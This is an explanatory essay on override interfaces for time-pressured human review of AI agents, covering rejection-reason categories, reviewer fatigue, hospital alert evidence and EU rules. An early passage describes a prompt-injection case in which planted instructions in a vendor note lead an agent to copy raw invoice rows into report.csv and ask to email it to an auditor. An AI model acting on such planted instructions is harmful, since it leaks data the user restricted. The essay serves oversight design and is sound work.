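# Override interfaces for time-pressured human oversight of AI: reason categories, recording at the moment of decision, and reviewer fatigue

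## What an override interface does and where the evidence comes from

An override interface is the part of an AI system that lets a person approve, change or refuse an action the system is about to take. Companies that sell AI agents (programs that use a language model and tools such as email or file storage to carry out tasks in several steps) build in these interfaces so that a person sees consequential actions before they happen. Hospitals have used something similar for more than twenty years, a warning that appears when a doctor orders a risky combination of drugs. Most of the field evidence on people overruling machines under time pressure, and on the reasons they give, comes from these warnings.

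Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then requests permission to send report.csv to the auditor. That request is a *proposal*, an action that an AI system puts to a person before carrying it out. The person who answers it is the *reviewer*.

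How much the reviewer can find out depends on what the screen shows. A conventional prompt briefly describes the next step, which looks fine here because the agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The problem arose several steps earlier, in where the file's contents came from. A reviewer with ten seconds and one line of text may well miss it.

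The reviewer then makes a decision, and the survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) shows that products differ in the options they offer. ChatGPT Actions offers only allow and deny, Cursor gives administrators a scale from allow to deny with a warning and an extra check in between, and Devin lets the user attach comments or changes to a plan. For most purposes, the options are to approve the proposal, modify it (send the totals, drop the rows) or reject it. A *rejection* is the reviewer's refusal to let the proposal go ahead as made.

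After a reviewer rejects an action, the interface may ask why. The reviewer answers in free text or picks a *reason code*, a fixed option from a list. If the question comes in the same step as the rejection, this is *recording at the decision*. The reason is useful because objections differ in kind. Sending the raw rows is *illegal* here, meaning that a binding rule, the user's own restriction, forbids it whatever the merits. Sending correct totals with a curt demand for payment would be *inappropriate*, since the rules allow it but it is wrong for this case. Sending the totals before the last invoices have come in would be *bad timing*. Once the reason is recorded, the agent might rebuild the file, an administrator might block raw rows from leaving at all, or the entry might stay in a log that nobody opens.

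### Rejecting a proposal and overriding an alert

*Override* is the general word for a person's decision against a machine's advice. It covers both a rejection, in which a person turns down the machine's proposal, and an *alert override*, in which a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning. In an alert override, the person makes the proposal and the software issues the warning in response.

Haste produces too few overrides of AI agents but too many overrides of hospital drug alerts. Someone who carelessly clicks through an approval prompt lets the agent act, while someone who clicks through a drug alert goes ahead with their own order, which they have already thought about at least once.

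Hospitals ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert, which adds a little work to the hurried choice. If an interface asks someone reviewing an AI's actions for a reason only after a rejection, the extra work falls on the careful choice. Approving takes one click, while rejecting takes a click and an explanation, so a reviewer who is short of time has a motive to approve. Hospital data can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because the prompt there works in the opposite direction. This difference is the main reason not to simply copy a hospital menu into an agent's approval screen.

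### Which hospital findings carry over

People who must give a reason before they can continue working probably behave much the same in AI oversight as in medicine, because the behavior requires only a list, a deadline and a form that accepts anything. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, gathered a year of alert data from ten US clinical sites. They cite earlier studies in which doctors who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen, and they suspect that many users given a list pick the first item or an arbitrary one. In primary care, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, found that prescribers chose "other" in 98 of 496 overrides and explained themselves in only 18.

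*Habituation*, in which people respond less to a prompt because they have seen it many times, should carry over too. The nearest evidence on agents is indirect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports, and in 80 of them actions had gone through on automatic approval, a mode that some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Deliberately switching prompts off is different from ceasing to read them, and user reports cannot show how common either habit is.

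Override rates reflect the quality of the alerts at least as much as the behavior of the doctors. At the ten sites, users overrode 91% of the alerts, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found averages from 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. The hospital system evaluated in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* had an initial acceptance rate of 11.8%. One of its frequent alerts fired when two blood thinners appeared within the same 14-day window, even if the patient never took them together, in which case overriding it is correct. The evaluation concludes that most overrides were justified, partly because the pharmacists seldom recommended a change (3.2%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the reviewing pharmacists also overrode the most common alerts more than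 90% of the time. Still, an override rate near 90% can result from poor alerts and sensible users. How often people will reject an AI agent's proposals depends on how often the agent proposes something bad, and drug-alert studies don't measure that.

The criteria for what counts as an error may not carry over to AI agents either. Slight and colleagues' reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and for drug-drug interactions alone from 0% to 95%. Yet within each study that reported agreement between raters, it was high, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), because each team had first settled its criteria using published guidelines. Few such guidelines exist for the actions of AI agents. In *Oversight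 Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions reached a kappa of only 0.52. Writing down their own criteria may help teams close some of that gap, but until they do, whether an approval counts as wrong depends partly on who judges it.

### Hits, misses and base rates

Even when the right answer is known, judging a reviewer takes more than one number. Researchers on oversight take their measures from signal detection theory, the study of how people decide under uncertainty whether something is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) describe the overseer's job in these terms in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and so does *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight. According to the framework, oversight suffers when the overseer cannot access cues, cannot see them or gets them too late, and when the overseer has too little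 attention, motivation or training.

Here the "signal" is a fault in the proposal. A *hit* is a rejection of a faulty proposal, a *miss* is an approval of a faulty one, and a *false alarm* is a rejection of a sound one. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which rightly judging that there is no signal is a "correct rejection". In this setting, "correct approval" is a clearer term because the person who makes that judgment approves the proposal.

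The table covers 100 proposals, of which 20 are assumed to deserve rejection. The reviewer's approval rates come from Hossain and colleagues, whose participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe proposals and 91.7% of the benign ones when given a conventional prompt.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty proposals | 9 hits | 11 misses | 20 |
| Sound proposals | 7 false alarms | 73 correct approvals | 80 |
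| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers approve, here 11 of 20. Hossain and colleagues report it together with the legitimate approval rate (73 of 80 in the table), because an interface could reduce the unsafe approval rate to zero by getting reviewers to reject everything.

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute. The reviewer in the table gets 82 of 100 proposals right, while a colleague who approves all 100 without reading them gets 80 right. If only 2 of the 100 were faulty, the colleague would score 98 and the reviewer about 91.

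The share of faulty proposals among all proposals, called the *base rate*, also affects how likely a rejection is to be correct. Half of the proposals in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious by design, so 54 of the 64 rejections under the conventional prompt were correct. In the table, 9 of 16 are correct. If only 2 in 100 proposals were faulty, a reviewer with the same skill would be right in about one rejection out of ten. Most reasons in the log would then explain why somebody stopped a good action, and a system that adjusted itself after every rejection would learn mainly from mistaken rejections. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewer searches just as hard when faults are rare.

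These numbers can change because the overseer's *sensitivity* changes or because their *criterion* does. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells faulty work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault the overseer requires before rejecting. The overseers in the study were five language models auditing restaurant recommendations, so the figures do not transfer to people. As the account of checking steps attached to a recommendation grew more detailed, one model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%, while the five models together caught more than 99% of the planted errors throughout. That model had begun rejecting on less evidence without getting better at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones.

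Chen and colleagues also counted *right-reason hits*, rejections that name the fault actually present. Counting these for human reviewers requires a recorded reason. Someone who blocks report.csv because they wrongly believe the auditor is not an approved recipient stops the leak but leaves a misleading reason in the log.

### Four purposes of a recorded reason

Wright and colleagues found little literature on why to collect override reasons, but they list four common purposes. A reason documents that the decider knew of the risk and had a rationale, which helps if harm follows or somebody sues. It also informs colleagues, so a pharmacist doesn't have to call to check an order. Having to give a reason may lead the decider to reconsider. In bulk, reasons show the system's maintainers which alerts users override and why.

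Designers tend to want one menu to serve all four purposes, but each purpose needs a different menu. Documentation requires detailed entries tied to a name. Improving the system requires candour, and people who expect a lawyer to read the entry will choose the defensible option over the blunt one. Asking for a reason influences decisions because answering takes effort, but that effort also drives people to type random characters or pick the top item on the list, which ruins the data. Colleagues need the details of the particular case, and the system has to deliver them. Wright and colleagues found options such as "defer to pharmacist" in systems that did not necessarily send the deferral to any pharmacist. Statistics, by contrast, require a few categories that mean the same thing in every case.

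When reviewers judge AI proposals, influencing their decisions is the purpose that override prompts serve worst, because having to justify a rejection discourages people from rejecting. A designer who wants the prompt to slow reviewers down would have to show it when they approve risky proposals instead.

Wright and colleagues did not measure whether recorded reasons achieve any of the four purposes, so the choice among them rests on argument. When a rejection has to take seconds, the reviewer's time is best spent on improving the system and informing whoever acts next. Software can do much of the documenting by logging who rejected what, when, and with which evidence on the screen, but only the reviewer can supply the reason.

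### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the consolidated text of the Act's article on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article explicitly mentions interface tools but does not require anyone to record a reason for an override.

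These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation listed in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

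## Illegal, inappropriate or badly timed: three different objections

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that reads patients' records and proposes orders for a doctor to approve or reject. The agent proposes starting apixaban, a blood thinner, for a woman whose irregular heartbeat raises her risk of a stroke, and the doctor rejects the order. The patient may have validly refused the drug, meaning she understood the choice, was capable of making it and made it freely. She may have had a stomach bleed last month that makes her bleeding risk too high. Or she may have surgery tomorrow, when a blood thinner would be dangerous, though the drug would suit her next week.

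If the system logs only the rejection, these situations look identical. But in one, the drug could go ahead only if the patient changed her mind; in another, only if her medical condition or the treatment on offer changed; and in the third, only at a later date.

### The definitions and their test questions

A proposal is *illegal* if a rule would forbid it even if it were the best action available. Treating the patient who refused is illegal in most legal systems, because a doctor may not treat a competent adult against her will, however much the treatment would help her. The rule can be a statute, a court order, a contract, an employer's absolute ban or a limit that the user set for the agent, as long as the reviewer has no power to make an exception. A guideline that advises against the drug but lets doctors depart from it for good reason does not count.

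Some laws fail this test too. Doctors have a legal duty to take reasonable care, and giving a blood thinner to someone with a recent bleed may breach it. But the duty would not prohibit the drug if it were the best action, so by this test the proposal is inappropriate rather than illegal. This is sensible because nobody can judge whether the doctor took reasonable care without looking closely at the patient's condition. If the patient has validly refused the drug, however, the doctor cannot give it, whatever the risks of bleeding or stroke.

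To identify an *inappropriate* proposal, the reviewer applies the definition directly and asks whether the proposal is permitted but wrong for this case. "Wrong" means worse than some available alternative, which may be a lower dose, another drug or no treatment. The question includes "permitted" because otherwise every illegal proposal would also be inappropriate, and the reviewer would have no way to choose between two true answers.

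*Bad timing* means that the action is acceptable in itself but wrong at this moment. The reviewer asks whether exactly the same action would have been right earlier or would be right later. If the doctor would accept apixaban next week only at half the dose, he is objecting to the dose. A proposal can also come too late. A short course of blood thinners to prevent clots makes sense in the days after surgery, but much less sense two months later, when the patient is up and walking. A button marked "not now" would misdescribe this objection, because waiting would make the problem worse.

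### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the hospital bans anyone from starting a blood thinner between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when no pharmacist is on duty to check the dose. The agent proposes starting the blood thinner apixaban at 11 p.m. The ban makes this proposal illegal, even if starting the drug is the best action. The proposal is also badly timed, because the same order would be fine at 6 a.m. Both labels are correct, since "illegal" and "inappropriate" describe why the reviewer objects, and "badly timed" describes how long the objection lasts.

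"Illegal" is the better entry here, since the doctor had no power to make an exception and a colleague who read "bad timing" might assume he could. The entry also needs an end time, or the system may treat an eight-hour ban as permanent. The surgery example becomes the same kind of case if the hospital flatly prohibits starting blood thinners on the day before an operation. The proposal is then illegal until tomorrow's surgery is over.

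An objection that a test result is missing is usually not about timing, although it can look that way. The doctor wants to wait two hours for the laboratory to report on kidney function, which partly determines the right dose of apixaban. He cannot say that the same action would be right later, because he doesn't yet know whether it is right at all. An order postponed until after the surgery can go ahead then if nothing else has changed, but here someone has to make a new decision once the laboratory reports.

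A different difficulty arises when the reviewer lacks the authority to approve an order. Suppose a junior doctor is reviewing the proposal, and the hospital reserves this decision for heart specialists. He would break a rule by approving even an ideal order, so the order seems "illegal" under the first test. But a specialist could approve the same order, because the rule restricts who may approve the drug, not whether the patient may have it. If someone later counted "illegal" entries to find out how often the agent proposes forbidden treatments, the count would include permitted ones.

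The tests can also miss a problem if the reviewer applies them to too small a part of the agent's work. For example, the agent might have been randomly assigning patients to one of two blood thinners and comparing the results without their consent. Apixaban is an ordinary treatment for this patient, so the order alone is unobjectionable, but it would advance an objectionable experiment. Emailing report.csv to the auditor was the same kind of permitted step. The reviewer should therefore test the action together with whatever it completes. "Illegal" is the right reason in this case, but the reviewer should add a note that the objection is to the plan, because blocking one order doesn't stop the experiment.

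A proposal can also rest on false facts. Suppose the agent recommends apixaban because the patient's record shows an irregular heartbeat, but the heart tracing belongs to another patient. The drug is permitted but wrong for her, so "inappropriate" fits the definition. That label also suggests that the agent weighed the case badly, when its recommendation may have been reasonable given the record. The record needs correcting, and until someone corrects it, other software that reads it may keep making the same mistake. The facts can be false even when the proposal is sound. The patient might need apixaban for a clot in her leg that the agent never mentioned. The doctor then approves the order, and if the interface asks for reasons only after rejections, the misplaced tracing goes unreported.

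### What the list needs besides these three

A reviewer who calls a proposal illegal, inappropriate or badly timed assumes that the facts in the proposal are true, that the decision is the reviewer's to make, and that the reviewer knows enough to make it. When one of these assumptions is false, the reviewer cannot quite honestly choose any of the three objections, so the list of reasons also needs options for *wrong facts*, *not mine to decide* and *cannot tell*.

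"Cannot tell" covers both the pending kidney result and a proposal the reviewer doesn't understand. It is the most debatable of the additions because a tired reviewer may use it for everything, as many prescribers did with "other" in the study by Slight and colleagues. But without it, an uncertain reviewer would have to approve a proposal they doubt or invent an objection to stop it, and the invented objection would then look like evidence about the agent. If the reviewer can add what is missing ("kidney result"), the entry is far more useful than "other".

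Reviewers can misuse "Not mine to decide" in a milder way, by passing on hard decisions they could have made themselves. This misuse at least shows up in the data, because the person who receives the proposal can report that it was sent to the wrong person.

### The AHRQ taxonomy

A working group funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has built a much longer list of override reasons, intended for nearly any kind of medical advice from software. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) presents the original version. PC CDS, or patient-centered clinical decision support, is software that advises clinicians, patients or carers while taking account of factors such as the patient's preferences.

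The group found override reasons in 30 articles and collected another 150 reasons from three health systems, two decision-support tool developers and one electronic records vendor. They sorted these into themes, interviewed four experts, and had eight team members sort the collected reasons into the draft categories. After a second round of interviews with six people, they checked the resulting categories against free-text reasons from a recent study.

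Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, then wrote short phrases for users to see. By then the taxonomy had six domains and 28 subdomains. It covers software that recommends an action as well as software that warns against one, so much of it also applies to rejecting an AI's proposals. Only two subdomains, 1.2 and 1.5, explicitly describe alert overrides.

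The table sorts the subdomains by the tests given above. The sorting is an interpretation, and several subdomains fall under more than one heading.

| Objection | AHRQ subdomains | Examples of the 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Part of 3.3 (policy or guideline contradicts the action) | "Institutional policy" |
| Inappropriate | About 20, mostly in domains 1, 4, 5 and 6 | "Risks outweigh benefits", "Patient prefers alternative" |
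| Bad timing | 2.1 (too little time), 2.2 (wrong time in the workflow), part of 1.6 (not a priority now) | "Will address in next visit", "Remind me in ____" |
| Wrong facts | 1.3 (already done), part of 1.1 (patient not eligible) | "Already performed" |
| Not mine to decide | 2.3 (wrong recipient) | "Not my role" |
| Cannot tell | 2.4 (awaiting results or advice), 6.5 (recommendation unclear) | "Awaiting ____", "Unclear recommendation" |

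The taxonomy has no category for illegal actions. The nearest is subdomain 3.3, which combines binding policies with guidelines that doctors may depart from. It belongs to a domain about disagreement with the evidence. One of the subdomain's two suggested phrases is "Payer policy", which usually concerns who will pay for a treatment rather than whether it is allowed.

A patient's refusal comes under preferences and values. In the 2024 report, an entry stating that a patient does not accept transfusions is an example of a cultural or religious reason. The report also has a category for unexplained refusals, but marks it as one to avoid because it doesn't show why the patient refused. Discouraging its use makes sense if the aim is to learn why patients refuse, but not if the aim is to establish legality, because a competent patient's refusal generally binds the doctor even without an explanation.

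One domain is mostly about timing, but it combines two problems. Tomorrow's surgery affects when the patient should have the drug, while "I am busy", one of the phrases for 2.2, is about when the message reached its reader. A doctor dealing with an emergency may dismiss a well-timed proposal, and if the log then records "bad timing", a reader may conclude that the agent misjudged when to start treatment. The 2.4 phrase "Awaiting ____" is in the same domain, although the reviewer who picks it may eventually conclude that the drug is wrong at any time. "Not a priority in this visit" also concerns timing, but it is in domain 1, among reasons why the advice doesn't apply to the patient.

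The blood-thinner example suggests that the subdomains overlap, although the 2025 report describes them as mutually exclusive. A high bleeding risk could be recorded as "Risks outweigh benefits" (4.1), "Risk of ____" (4.3) or "Contraindication: ____" (4.4). A doctor in a hurry could use any of them to mean the same thing, but an analyst would count them separately. Contraindications, meaning conditions that make a treatment unsuitable, were in domain 1 in 2024 and moved to domain 4 in 2025.

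Boxwala and colleagues illustrate their wording with a sample screen that recommends apixaban for a patient at risk of stroke. The override reasons it offers are "Contraindication: GI bleeding" (bleeding in the gut), "Medication is expensive" and "Other". A doctor whose patient has refused the drug or is about to have surgery would have to choose "Other", which has no code in the sample.

The taxonomy is large, but the evidence behind it is thin. All the articles on decision-support software dealt with tools for clinicians. The original report acknowledges that the taxonomy had no formal validation, although the later one calls the subdomains validated. Four people commented on the draft phrases, and nobody had piloted the taxonomy in a working clinic. By design, it also excludes faults in the software's own data. It is a good source of candidate reasons and wording tested on colleagues,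 but it can't show that reviewers under pressure would choose the same reason for the same case.

### Robots that refuse orders and courts that review decisions

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz worked on the reverse problem in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015). They wanted a robot to be able to turn down a person's order and explain why. They proposed five conditions for accepting an order, which amount to these questions:

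- Does the robot know how to do the action?
- Is it physically able to do it?
- Can it do it now, given its other goals?
- Does its social role oblige it to do what this person asks?
- Would the action violate a normative principle?

The robot has grounds to refuse if the answer to any of these questions is unfavourable. The question about timing corresponds to "bad timing" and the last question roughly to "illegal". The question about roles resembles "not mine to decide", since both concern who has standing to direct the action. None of the questions covers whether the order is a good idea, except where it is bad enough to count as harmful. The robot leaves that judgment to the person. Human reviewers are there largely to make that judgment, so a rejection menu copied from this scheme would lack the objection they are best placed to raise.

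Briggs and Scheutz also showed that giving a reason for a refusal can help resolve it. When a person told their robot to walk off the edge of a table, it refused and said it was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and it walked. Without the reason, the person would not have known what to offer. An AI agent that learns only that the doctor said no has a similar problem. It might propose a lower dose when the doctor's reason was that the patient had refused the drug.

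Administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions, has long distinguished illegal decisions from inappropriate ones. In England, a court reviewing an official's decision considers whether it was lawful, and generally not whether the court would have decided the same way. In Australia, courts review legality, while the Administrative Review Tribunal can reconsider the merits and substitute the decision it thinks correct or preferable. The distinction has lasted partly because the two kinds of review need different knowledge. The same is true in the hospital, where a lawyer can advise on what a valid refusal requires but may not be able to weigh a stomach bleed against the risk of a stroke.

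The legal categories don't fit a rejection menu exactly. In a 1984 case about union membership at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, Lord Diplock grouped the grounds for review as illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. Irrationality covers decisions so unreasonable that no sensible person could have reached them, which makes a decision unlawful if it is bad enough on the merits. An interface should not copy that rule, because reviewers would start using "illegal" for anything they thought was terrible. Lawyers also count acting without authority as illegality, and they have no separate heading for a badly timed decision. A court can manage without those distinctions because it usually has only to uphold the decision or set it aside, but a hospital needs to know whether to send a rejected order to a specialist or bring it back next week.

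### What platforms do when they can avoid the legal ground

These schemes divide objections on paper. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, provides evidence of what happens in practice when a form offers "illegal" next to an easier option. A platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts relied on, whether automation played a part, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under that ground. Platforms also send their statements to a public database, which has been running since September 2023 according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

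The comparison has limits. A platform's terms of service are rules too, so a breach of them is not "inappropriate" in the sense used here. Companies also file these statements in enormous numbers, often from templates, and no reviewer is working under time pressure. The data are useful for studying incentives and category design, but not the effects of time pressure.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of them and the law in 0.2%. The shopping site AliExpress filed two thirds of the statements that cited the law.

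*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent data, which cover 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025. At Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99% of all statements concerned actions that the platform took on its own initiative under its own terms. Most of the eight filed no own-initiative statements on the ground of illegality. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that they report content under their terms when it breaks both the terms and the law. X says it takes no measures on its own initiative on the basis of illegality.

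These platforms may remove more illegal content than their stated grounds suggest. The form has a field for marking content removed under the terms as also illegal, but only Snapchat used it systematically, marking 28.9% of cases. We can't infer the other platforms' rates from this figure, but it shows how much illegality a record can hide when two grounds are true and the decider may choose either. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring the spread of illegal content as one of the database's three objectives, which is very hard to meet when platforms mostly cite their terms.

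The labels are also less reliable than they appear from the percentages. In the 2023 data, Facebook gave a breach of its own terms as the legal ground for content it had marked illegal. Amazon did the opposite, naming German laws on packaging and electronic waste in about 8% of its statements under the "terms" heading.

The form that Kaushal and colleagues describe provides the same space for a legal ground as for a contractual one, so platforms probably avoid the legal ground because of what they would have to write there. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites the argument that a platform's terms are easier to invoke than national laws, which may differ between member states. It adds that a broad category may be safer for a company worried about enforcement. A doctor choosing between "illegal" and "inappropriate" may have similar worries. Choosing "illegal"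 means making a legal claim that he may feel unqualified to make, and it implies that the hospital's software tried to do something forbidden.

Ranucci and colleagues also blame the form. Besides the ground, a platform has to choose one of 17 categories, three of which are catch-alls. One catch-all is for other violations of the platform's terms, yet its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which the specific categories already cover. Content that fits a specific category also violates the platform's terms if they prohibit it, so the platform often has two accurate options and no rule for choosing between them.

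To see whether a classifier with nothing to lose would also favour the catch-all, they had a language model sort passages from the policies of 31 services. The model assigned it more often than any other category, in 21.4% of all assignments. This is weak support. One of the researchers checked a sample, and only 12% of the model's catch-all assignments in it matched her own judgment. The overlap between the categories is visible in the published form, however, and doesn't depend on the model. (The paper also treats the 99.8% as the share of statements that use the catch-all category. The original figure is the share that cite the platform's terms as their ground.)

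In a rejection menu, the visible description of "inappropriate" must explicitly exclude illegal proposals. Otherwise reviewers will use it for those too, as the platforms use "violates our terms" for illegal content, because it is always true and never awkward to choose. Reviewers might also be more willing to pick a plainer label than "illegal", such as "against a rule", though none of these studies tested that.

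### Which reason to record when two apply

Two objections can apply at once, even when the categories are carefully defined. The patient may have refused the drug and also have surgery tomorrow. If the doctor picks "bad timing", the agent may propose the drug again next week even though she has refused it.

A fixed order of precedence would prevent this mistake. Reviewers would record "illegal" first, then "inappropriate", then "bad timing", because the objection likely to last longest should go on the record. Surgery is over in a day, a bleeding risk may take months to fall, and a patient's refusal stands until she changes her mind. A fixed order also makes records comparable, since two doctors who notice the same two problems will enter the same reason. The platform data show what can happen without a fixed order.

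The ranking of objections doesn't always match how long they last. If the agent proposes apixaban at 11 p.m. for a patient with a recent bleed, the bleeding risk continues after the night-time ban ends at 6 a.m. If the reviewer records only the ban, the agent would propose the drug again in the morning. The additional options are also hard to rank. "Not mine to decide" seems to belong at the top, because the views of someone without authority shouldn't settle the matter. But a junior doctor who knows that the patient has refused should say so rather than just pass the proposal to a specialist.

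Taken literally, a fixed order also requires the doctor to rule out every legal objection before he can record the surgery he noticed at once. He won't do that in ten seconds. But someone reading the log might take "bad timing" to mean that he had checked for a refusal and found none. And since the order always drops the lower-ranked reason, the hospital would undercount timing faults. If many of the patients with surgery tomorrow had also refused the drug, the log might not show that the agent ignores the operating schedule.

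Letting reviewers tick a second reason would avoid most of this. Snapchat's use of the extra field shows that a second reason can capture information the main one leaves out. But only one platform of eight used that field systematically, and reviewers short of time are unlikely to be much more diligent, so they will usually give only one reason.

On balance, the order of the objections is worth having as a tie-breaker for reviewers who have already noticed two, but they shouldn't have to work through it as a checklist before choosing one. When both objections are temporary, the one that ends later should take priority. Because reviewers don't have to check for every objection, an entry of "bad timing" means only that the reviewer saw a problem with the timing. Once the surgery is over, someone still has to check whether the patient has refused the drug before the drug order goes ahead.

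## What each reason should change in the system

Every option on a rejection menu takes time to read, so two reasons should be separate options only if the software or a colleague will respond to them differently. If the AHRQ taxonomy's three phrases for a high bleeding risk would all lead the agent to stop proposing apixaban for patients who have recently bled, the menu needs only one of them. Surgery scheduled for tomorrow needs a separate option, because the agent should propose the same drug again later.

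A label can also be too broad to act on. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a medication alert that reached physicians before the pharmacists had finished their part of the check. An alert about suicide risk relied on the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis for the current admission, and another alert fired when outpatient staff opened a record. The study lists the main concern in all three cases as "Design", so an engineer can't tell from the label whether to change the trigger, the data source or the recipient.

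### The consequence of each reason

An override marked "Illegal" should lead to a rule that covers all similar cases. If the agent proposed apixaban for a woman who had validly refused it, it may propose other treatments that patients have refused, so the rule should block those too. Somebody should also search past approvals for the same breach, since an earlier reviewer with only ten seconds to decide may have approved one. But a mistaken click could ban a lawful treatment across the hospital, so the software should block the single order at once and apply the general rule only after someone with the authority to do so confirms it.

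"Inappropriate" should create a preference that applies only to similar cases. The agent should propose apixaban less often for patients with a recent stomach bleed, without changing how often it proposes the drug for other patients.

When a reviewer chooses "bad timing", the software should postpone the order and propose it again once a stated condition holds, such as the end of the surgery, without changing the agent's assessment of the drug. If the proposal came too late, the software should close the matter and try to propose earlier next time. Proposals often come too late in programming. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected code fixes by AI agents. The most common theme was that the fix had lost its relevance over time, with 17.3% inactive for long periods and 5.9% superseded by other changes.

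*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in 15 primary care clinics of an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors could decline the recommendation, so their task was closer to reviewing an AI's proposal than responding to a drug-safety warning is. They chose "remind me next visit" in 182 of 1,243 firings and overrode the alert in another 742. In 650 of those overrides, doctors said they would repeat the blood-pressure reading, review the chart or talk to the patient. Nearly nine in ten overrides therefore meant "not yet", but a count of overrides alone would make them look like disagreement.

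"Next visit" is a poor condition for bringing back an alert when the reading takes five minutes to repeat. As with the pending kidney result, "cannot tell" describes this objection better than "bad timing", and the software should repeat the alert when the new reading is available. The deferral figures need some caution because doctors had to justify an override but not a deferral, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some deferred to get around the alert.

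When a reviewer chooses "Wrong facts", the system should send a correction to whoever maintains the record and hold back any proposal that depends on the disputed entry. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that prescribers at one large hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. In 52% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug since the allergy was recorded, yet prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4% of overrides. Having taken a drug doesn't prove that the allergy entry is wrong, but it is a good reason to check. If nobody checks, the patient may keep triggering alerts, which averaged 11 for each of these patients.

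The remaining two reasons need simpler responses. "Not mine to decide" should send the proposal to someone else, and "cannot tell" should make the software fetch the missing information.

### Treating overrides as preference data

Some developers want to use rejections to train the system as well as to trigger repairs. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a way to do this with clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations. It borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Singh, Gupta and colleagues work for a company, Altitude, and developed the framework while running such a system in live care. They say validation is under way, but there is no published evidence yet that the framework works.

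It sorts overrides into five types, each of which updates a different part of the system. The table's last column is an interpretation.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the system updates | Nearest menu reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system lacks | Its description of the patient | Wrong facts |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | Its estimate of how good the action is | Inappropriate |
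| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Neither model; the override stays out of the training data | Bad timing |
| Protocol | Must follow an institutional rule | Its description of the organisation's rules | Illegal, or not mine to decide |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the action | Its estimate of the clinician's skill | None |

To learn from disagreements, the framework uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference in value between two options into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

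P(a′ ≻ r | s, c, κ) = σ(β(κ) · [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])

- r is the system's recommendation, a′ is what the clinician did instead, and a′ ≻ r means that the clinician preferred a′.
- P is the probability of that preference, given everything after the vertical bar.
- s is the patient's state, and c is the payment contract and organisation the clinician works under.
- R is the true value of an action in that state and setting, which the system has to estimate.
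- κ (kappa) is the clinician's capability in the relevant field, from 0 to 1. It has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between raters.
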